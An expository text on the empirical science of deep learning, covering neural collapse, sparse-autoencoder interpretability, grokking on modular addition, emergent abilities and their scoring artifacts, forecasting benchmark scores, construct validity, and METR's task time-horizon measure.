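The law describes the state that training approaches, but not how close a network will be to it after a given number of steps. This makes the law hard to refute, since a network that has not collapsed may need more training. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurements in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* and confirmed the collapse in most cases. But in one architecture, the variation within classes did not become negligible on two of the datasets. They concluded that the law is not fully universal, though they think it describes many realistic cases correctly.

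### Why the classes spread out

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed an explanation that leaves out nearly all of the network. A large network can fit almost any labels, so they assumed that training could move each example's point freely. The only variables are these points and the final layer's weights. They called this the unconstrained features model, where "features" means the last layer's activations.

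Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the parameters, which in this model also applies to the activations. They proved that simplex arrangements are then the only global minima. Training also can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, because at every other point where the slope is zero, moving in some direction lowers the loss.

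The three-class case shows why the class means form a simplex. The loss is low when the right class scores much higher than the wrong ones, but the penalty grows with the length of the vectors. If the means have length 1 and are at right angles, and the weights match them, the right class scores 1 and the wrong ones score 0. At 120 degrees the wrong ones score −0.5, so vectors of the same length give a gap of 1.5 instead of 1. The calculation is the same for every example of a class, so they all end up at the same point.

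This argument does not depend on the photographs, so it would give the same arrangement if the labels were random, provided that the classes were equally large and the network could fit them. A perfect simplex is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a real pattern.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) summarizes two objections to this simplification. The first is that the points in the simplified model do not move during training as they do in a full network. The second is that the best arrangement may differ from that of a full network, where some arrangements require larger weights in the earlier layers, depending on the data.

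Later proofs cover whole networks. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, claim the first proof of collapse for networks trained end to end. The proof requires a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end, which is unusual in practice. Súkeník and colleagues then studied two common architectures, transformers and residual networks (in which each block adds a correction to its input). They proved that the best possible parameters give an approximately collapsed arrangement, and that the approximation improves with depth. In their experiments, deeper image networks collapsed more. The theorem assumes classes of equal size and concerns only the best parameters, so it doesn't prove that training finds them.

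Engineers can use this result to save memory. Since the final weights will form a simplex, Zhu and colleagues fixed them in that arrangement from the start and reduced the number of last-layer activations to the number of classes. On one standard image network, this cut memory use by more than 20 per cent without reducing accuracy on new photographs.

### What collapse says about new examples

Papyan and colleagues suggested that neural collapse also improves generalization. In 18 of their 21 combinations, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and accuracy fell in the other three combinations, which included two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the largest dataset. In one of these, it fell from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent. The gains also don't establish that the collapse improved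 accuracy, only that the two happened at the same time.

Hui and colleagues did not find this collapse on new photographs. In every network they tested, the points for test photographs of the same class stayed spread out. They also trained the same network on sets of 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With more training data, the test points became less spread out, as one would expect of a more accurate network, but the training points were more spread out at the end of training. Ranking these networks by the spread of their training points alone would have put them in the wrong order.

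Collapse can be harmful if the network is later adapted to another task. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of photograph into two groups of five, animals and objects. If every photograph in a group lands on the same point, the last layer doesn't distinguish a frog from a horse. A classifier that uses only these points can then sort at most 20 per cent of the photographs correctly into the original ten kinds.

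Hui and colleagues tested a milder version. They trained networks on two broad groups, saved copies at different stages, and retrained each copy to recognize the original classes. Copies that had collapsed more did worse. The copies had also trained for different lengths of time, so something else that changes during training could partly explain this. The result is still evidence against using collapse as a general measure of what a network has learned.

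### Language models do not collapse

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse, and language modelling violates all of them.

| Usual condition | Situation in their language models |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than there are activations in the last layer | 29,233 tokens, but at most 1,024 activations |
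| Equally large classes | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| The same input always has the same label | "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma only three quarters of the time |
| Training continues towards zero loss | At most ten passes through the text |

The limit on the number of classes is purely geometric. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. The third violation is more fundamental, because no amount of training can remove the uncertainty about what follows "Once upon a time".

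Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories to see how much of the pattern remained. In larger and longer-trained models, the class means were spread more evenly in all directions, and the predicted token was more often the one with the nearest mean. They also report that variation within classes fell sharply as the models grew. However, the final-layer weights did not line up with the class means.

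That last finding depends on the formula. The usual measure divides the variation within two classes by the squared distance between their means, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change it. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. The same scaling lowers their measure by a factor of 100, even though the arrangement hasn't changed. They also found that the class means get longer in wider models, so some of the reported collapse may be a change of scale. Abrahao reports that the same modified formula produced a false hundredfold trend in an earlier version of his work.

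Abrahao used measures that don't depend on scale and found no consistent trend with model size in 14 language models from three families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. He divided the variation in their activations into three parts: differences between broad categories of next token, between tokens in the same category, and between contexts that precede the same token. In 13 of the models, context accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variation, whereas under full collapse it would account for none.

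Abrahao argues that the model needs the information in this variation, and that the variation is not a sign of unfinished training. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" belong to the same category. If the choice between them depends on context, the activations must differ between contexts that favor "tea" and those that favor "coffee", so the category can't shrink to one point. For categories with two tokens, he proves that the spread must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which token comes next. He only conjectures that this proportionality holds for larger categories, but he tested a related prediction on four models, each with four ways of forming categories. In all 16 cases, categories in which context mattered more to the choice of token also had a larger spread between their tokens. This is a candidate for a new law where neural collapse fails, though so far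 it rests on a single recent preprint.

Training also seems to proceed quite differently than in an image classifier. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, the share of variation that lies between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps. It then fell to 5 to 7 per cent, and partly recovered in four of six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout.

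### Finding features and naming them

Even where neural collapse holds exactly, the collapsed activations for a training photograph contain only its class, which was already known from the label. They don't show how the network recognized, say, a frog. To find out, researchers look for the features the network represents while computing its answer, such as "green" or "has an eye".

If they already have a property in mind, they can collect examples with and without it and find the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups. This method, called probing, finds only what somebody thought of looking for. The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations h as a sum:

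h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for all inputs and form a kind of dictionary. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on are the non-negative strengths of the features in one particular input. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

A person, or more often a language model, names each feature afterwards by reading the texts where the feature is strongest and writing a short description, such as "legal language". A reasonable test is whether someone who knows only the description can predict where the feature will be strong in other texts.

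This procedure assumes that few features are present at once. Suppose a network with two activations represents three features, using directions 120 degrees apart. This is a small case of superposition, the overlap between features that may also explain part of the scaling laws. Suppose also that each feature has strength 1 when present. If only the first feature is present, the activations measured along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature seems half as strong as it is. If all three are present, they cancel out and every measurement is zero.

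The procedure also assumes that each feature is a single direction, with more of the property farther along it. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and no single direction can represent a circle. The procedure further assumes that each feature is contained in one layer. Most sparse autoencoders read one layer at a time, so a feature that the network builds up over several layers may appear only in fragments.

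Once the layer and the dictionary are fixed, the strength of a feature is as measurable as sharpness, but another laboratory may end up with a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting parameters of the autoencoder. Most of the features in a large dictionary for one language model did not reappear in the second run. The size of the dictionary also matters, since a larger one may replace a single feature for punctuation with separate ones for commas and full stops. It is therefore safer to treat such a dictionary as one useful description of the activations than as a list of the network's parts.

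A convincing name for a feature does not prove that the network learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random parameters. In automatic tests of their descriptions, the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained networks. Random networks still preserve some of the structure of their input text, and the autoencoder can pick that up. Any claim about what a network gained from training therefore needs a random network as a control.

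Interventions give better evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in one of its language models that was strong in texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its strength, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects behaviour in a way that fits its name. But they had set it far above its normal range, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers. Adjusting features can also be less effective than simpler methods. In *AxBench* (2025), asking the model in words to include a concept worked better than adjusting features from sparse autoencoders.

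### A network that adds on a clock

In one small network, researchers understood the mechanism well enough to derive new quantities from it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

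The training loss soon fell close to zero, but the network still did badly on new pairs. Thousands of steps later, the test loss dropped abruptly, with little earlier sign in either loss curve, and the network could add pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and found that it added numbers by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network places each number a at an angle w × a on a circle, where w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees, and represents it by the cosine and sine of this angle. It then combines two numbers using a school formula:

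cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single value of w, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one, too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses several values of w, called frequencies, and adds the scores. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

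This explanation led the researchers to two measurements that would have been hard to think of from the loss curves alone. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the network's output that uses the key frequencies and calculated how well it did. For the excluded loss, they removed that part and tested what was left on the training pairs. Removing the key frequencies should raise the loss only slightly if the network is just memorizing, but much more if it is adding by rotation.

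The restricted loss was already falling and the excluded loss rising well before the test loss dropped, while the ordinary curves looked almost flat. The network had therefore developed the rotation method gradually, alongside the memorized answers. The test loss fell suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized part, which had been interfering with the answers to new pairs. The change was abrupt in the test loss but gradual in the other two measures, as can happen when researchers find a better variable.

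Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered, and another run may settle on different ones. They could use the measures to explain the jump afterwards, but could not have used them alone to predict at the start when it would happen. The measures are also specific to this task. To calculate a restricted loss for a chatbot's legal advice, researchers would first have to find out how the chatbot produces it.

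Later work has extended the result a little. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that modest changes to the architecture can lead a network to solve the same problem by a different procedure, which also uses circles but combines the numbers differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and gave evidence that the models add by rotating it. This extends the idea from a toy network to general-purpose models, but addition is an unusually easy case because people already know many ways to do it and can recognize them.

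### Whether different models learn the same representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models get larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model was trained on pictures and another on text. They think this happens because all these models are approaching the same statistical description of the world. If representations do converge, features found in one network are more likely to be useful for understanding another.

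Individual activations can't be compared directly across networks, since the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in another. Huh and colleagues instead gave pictures to one model and their captions to another, then listed each picture's nearest neighbours among the pictures and its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a thousand items would share about 1 per cent on average. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models, but even the highest scores were far below full agreement.

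Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on the similarity measure. Some measures rise with the width or depth of a network even when the representations have nothing in common. The researchers therefore shuffled the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and used the remaining similarity as a baseline. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall shape of two representations, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

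The narrower claim that remains is that different models may agree that a harbour is similar to a beach without agreeing on how far both are from a kitchen. This agreement doesn't imply that the models share features or mechanisms. Two networks can group the same items together for different reasons, just as the two kinds of adding network gave the same answers by different procedures.

### Could a network become a program?

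In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, Nakkiran doubts that anyone will achieve what he calls strong interpretability, a hand-written program that rivals the best trained models. He expects some structures inside networks to be interpretable, but only weakly. He also notes that the difficulty isn't specific to deep learning, and asks whether older methods that fit their training data exactly are always interpretable.

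The adding network does little to weaken Nakkiran's doubt about the strongest models. It seems to be an exception because a program for addition modulo 113 takes one line, but people knew that program long before they trained the network. Nobody has a comparable program for recognizing frogs or continuing a story, and the features found so far don't come close to supplying one.

In the same answer, he calls interpretability research a valuable first step and says that its results, as they become more general and precise, "essentially evolve into a theory". Simon and colleagues similarly expect the study of mechanisms to support their learning mechanics, as biology and physics support each other. This is compatible with Nakkiran's doubt, because a law requires much less than a complete explanation.

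The work on addition shows what such a step might look like. "This network adds by rotation at these frequencies" describes one trained network, and the next run may use other frequencies. "Networks trained on this task add by rotation" is more general, but it is false because some networks use the second procedure. "Networks trained on this task place the numbers on circles" covers both procedures. It is less detailed about the mechanism, but researchers can test it on any new network by measuring how much of the network's representation of the numbers consists of a few frequencies, without knowing in advance which ones.

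## Predicting abilities: sudden jumps and task scores

Before a laboratory pays for a large training run, it wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, but a scaling formula predicts only the loss. An engineer who knows that the next language model will reach a loss of 1.9 instead of 2.0 still doesn't know whether it will add three-digit numbers correctly or pass a law exam. Predicting those abilities requires relating the loss to scores on particular tasks, which often rise unevenly even though the loss falls smoothly.

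### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than guessing but large ones do much better. They conclude that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

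One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose only at 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). The threshold therefore depends on the models as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could lower it.

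A score that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. But PaLM, a later model of the same general type, did clearly better than guessing with 540 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, a larger model could acquire a dangerous one without warning in the results of smaller models.

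### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models improve steadily and that the scoring rule turns this improvement into a jump in scores.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

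| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The loss falls by almost half between the first two rows, but the score stays close to zero. Most of the rise in the score comes later, when only a few errors per answer remain.

Taking the negative logarithm of the whole-answer accuracy undoes this distortion. The accuracy is e^(−10 × loss), so its negative logarithm is ten times the loss. If the loss follows a power law, this logarithm follows one too, with the same exponent. A few small models would then be enough to forecast the jump, as long as the test has enough questions to distinguish an accuracy of 0.001 from zero. With 200 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.001 has an 82 per cent chance of getting none right.

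Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, the scores for longer answers jumped as expected. They then rescored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact answers.

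They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks with 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of these rules. One gives a mark only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This count is weaker evidence than it seems that the rules cause the jumps, because the most widely used rules would dominate any list of results either way.

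Changing the scoring rule while keeping the same task gave stronger evidence. On tasks where the LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

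Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They argued that all-or-nothing marking of long answers couldn't fully explain the jumps, because some occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

However, a single choice also involves a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark result as how often a hidden score exceeds some threshold. Suppose the hidden scores on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is zero. As the average score rises from −3 to −2, −1, 0 and 1, the success rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent. If the questions vary more in difficulty, so that the standard deviation is 3, the success rate rises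 from 16 per cent to 25, 37, 50 and 63 per cent over the same range. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard will therefore produce a sharper jump than one whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

### Jumps that remain

An answer is often useful only if all of it is correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Partial credit can also mislead. If the correct sum is 8,413, the answers 8,412 and 2,413 each contain one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 6,000. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the new scoring fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

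This counter-reply supports the claim that the jump is sharp, but not that it is unpredictable. A user may suddenly find a model useful for arithmetic even though an engineer with a better measure had predicted the change. To show that a jump is unpredictable, someone has to find it under smooth measures too.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such jumps. The researchers took copies of language models saved during training and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all improved markedly only after the loss on ordinary text had dropped below a certain level. The researchers therefore propose to define emergence by loss instead of model size. A scaling formula could then predict the compute at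 which an ability will appear, if the critical loss were already known. But the researchers found this level by testing models before and after they crossed it.

The small network that learned to add on a clock also improved suddenly, but during training rather than with increasing size. A scoring rule can't explain this because the jump appeared in the test loss, a smooth measure.

Before claiming that an ability is emergent, researchers should, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal measures that change before the score jumps. The paper also recommends removing worked examples from the prompt. Otherwise, a jump in arithmetic scores might reflect better use of the examples rather than better arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that some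 researchers attribute emergent abilities to a predictable improvement in using such examples, together with training to follow instructions.

### From loss to multiple-choice accuracy

Even without a jump, a task score is harder to predict than loss, because several steps separate the two. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Three models of increasing size assign these probabilities to the four names, and the rest to words that aren't among the options:

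| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Sydney | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Melbourne and Perth together | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Canberra's share among the four options | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on the right answer falls each time, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned to expect a well-known Australian city, but not yet which one is the capital.

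A forecaster who starts from the average loss on ordinary text must first estimate the loss on this particular answer. Little of that text concerns Australia's capital, so the average contains little information about the loss on the answer. The loss on the answer gives its probability, which is 10 per cent for the medium model. To get Canberra's share among the four options, the forecaster also needs the probabilities of the three wrong answers, which can't be calculated from the loss on the right one. The test then gives a mark of 1 if Canberra is the most probable option and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the mark, while a large one may not affect it.

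Averaging over many questions smooths out some of this variation but doesn't supply the missing information about wrong answers. If larger models assign more probability to wrong answers, accuracy can stagnate or fall while the loss improves.

According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), forecasters typically work in two stages. They fit one curve from the training budget to the average log-probability of the right answer, and another from that log-probability to accuracy. Any error in the first curve carries over into the second. The paper proposes predicting accuracy directly from the budget, and reports that this works on several popular benchmarks and for different ratios of training tokens to parameters.

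### When forecasts of task scores succeed

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report less encouraging results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalyzed existing data to see whether task performance, after a suitable transformation, follows a straight line when plotted against loss. The fit was close in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. They conclude that researchers still need to find out when such a law works.

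*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts task scores with a neural network instead of a formula. Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse, and the paper argues that no simple family of curves covers them all. The network is trained on the past scores and token-by-token losses of publicly available models. On 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for logistic (S-shaped) curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. A laboratory can use such a forecast to plan a training run, but the network doesn't give people a formula they can reason with.

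A more basic obstacle is that small models often score zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the tests easier by giving models hints. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't give away the answer. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words masked. The hint level H runs from 0, the original test, to 1, the complete solution.

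They tried this on Delphi, a series of language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Without hints, models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 per cent.

Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve both when the hints increased and when the models grew, so the researchers fitted a single equation. In its simplest form it is

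accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, the three βs are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The full version has three more constants for the lowest and highest possible scores. The equation implies a fixed exchange rate between hints and compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for example, a hint level of 0.5 would help as much as multiplying the compute by about 32.

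Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The best forecast for Delphi used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences the choice of each token. It was based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations and came within 3 percentage points of the score of a model trained with a thousand times the compute. The larger model got 25.9 per cent of the problems right, and an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across the model families and benchmarks tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

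This is strong evidence that small models with a score of zero differ in ways that matter for larger ones. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and the exchange rate is closer to constant for some combinations of models and hints than for others. The main comparison also left out tests on which every model in a family scored zero without hints, because predicting another zero would be trivial. People most want to forecast abilities that no existing model has, but nobody can check such a forecast until some model succeeds.

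### What a benchmark measures

Predicting a benchmark score is worthwhile only if the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Social scientists call this property construct validity, where a "construct" is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term "construct" to the abilities of language models. A test of "mathematical reasoning" might instead measure how well a model reads long questions, or whether it saw the answers in training.

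*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check this. Face validity means that the test looks reasonable, and content validity means that its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. A mathematics test with only addition would lack content validity. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of something else.

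A correlation of 0.9 between thirty models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks is good evidence of convergent validity. But if both benchmarks also have a correlation of 0.9 with a test of legal knowledge, all three may just reflect how large and well trained each model is. Models that are better at one thing are often better at most others, so a low correlation is more informative than a high one.

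Statisticians usually handle this with a latent factor model, which treats each score as a hidden ability times a constant for that test, plus some error. They estimate the hidden abilities from the correlations between scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) write that, for AI, the resulting factors are hard to interpret and that they change whenever a new generation of models joins the sample.

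### Scales for the demands of a question

Zhou and colleagues instead start from the questions, using 18 scales they wrote to describe what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person needs to answer it). Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

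The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The scales are therefore human-interpretable, though a question's level is still a judgement rather than a physical measurement.

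They then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each scale, they plotted each model's success rate against the demand level, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of the natural sciences, the largest Llama model had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Copying the 699 hardest questions 500 times would reduce this percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same. The ability therefore doesn't depend on the number of questions at each level, but it could change if someone replaced the questions at level 5 with harder ones that GPT-4o also rates as 5.

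The ratings make it possible to check directly what benchmarks measure. The questions of a civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also demand considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score doesn't show which ability is missing. The questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time do concern time, but they cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't distinguish well between stronger and weaker models.

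Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 18 demands and the guessing number. They compared it with a similar predictor that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text. The table shows the probability that each predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would give 0.5, as would assigning every question the model's average score.

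| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings did no better than the language model on familiar tasks but lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if the ratings capture something general about difficulty and not just the style of a benchmark. Once the questions are rated, training the forest for one model takes 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

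Forecasts for new benchmarks are still far from reliable, and they are worse for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers think one reason is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so measuring stronger ones requires harder questions and extended scales.

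The inputs to these predictions are easier to interpret than the predictions themselves. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands level 4, it is easy to see why the model will probably fail. But the predictions come from a random forest, which a person can't follow the way they could follow an equation. Zhou and colleagues describe simpler formulas that compare abilities with demands, but recommend the more powerful random forest. The method also needs a model's answers to many rated questions, so it can predict how an existing model will do on a new question, but not what an untrained model will be able to do once it is trained.

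Other researchers can reuse the scales. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses ratings on 16 dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions. But those ratings also come from GPT-4o, so this reuse doesn't show that a different rater would assign the same levels. The Volume scale depends least on such judgements because it is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task. GPT-4o estimated that time too, but researchers could measure it by timing volunteers.

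## Task length as a measure of AI ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and uses those times to measure AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

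The horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, because AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors corrects this misreading and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

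### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A program marks every attempt.

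To time all but the shortest tasks, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the length is one hour. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

The contractors knew their field but not the particular project. When METR gave contractors problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so an hour on this scale is an hour of work by someone skilled in the field but new to the project.

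Leaving out failed attempts also matters. The contractors' horizon would be only about 1.5 hours if measured by the method used for models, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this too low, because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to another task.

Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. The researchers then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

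chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the logistic function again. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model attempts one task at each of five lengths, eight times each:

| Task length | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
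|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 | 88% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 7 | 88% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 0% | 6% |

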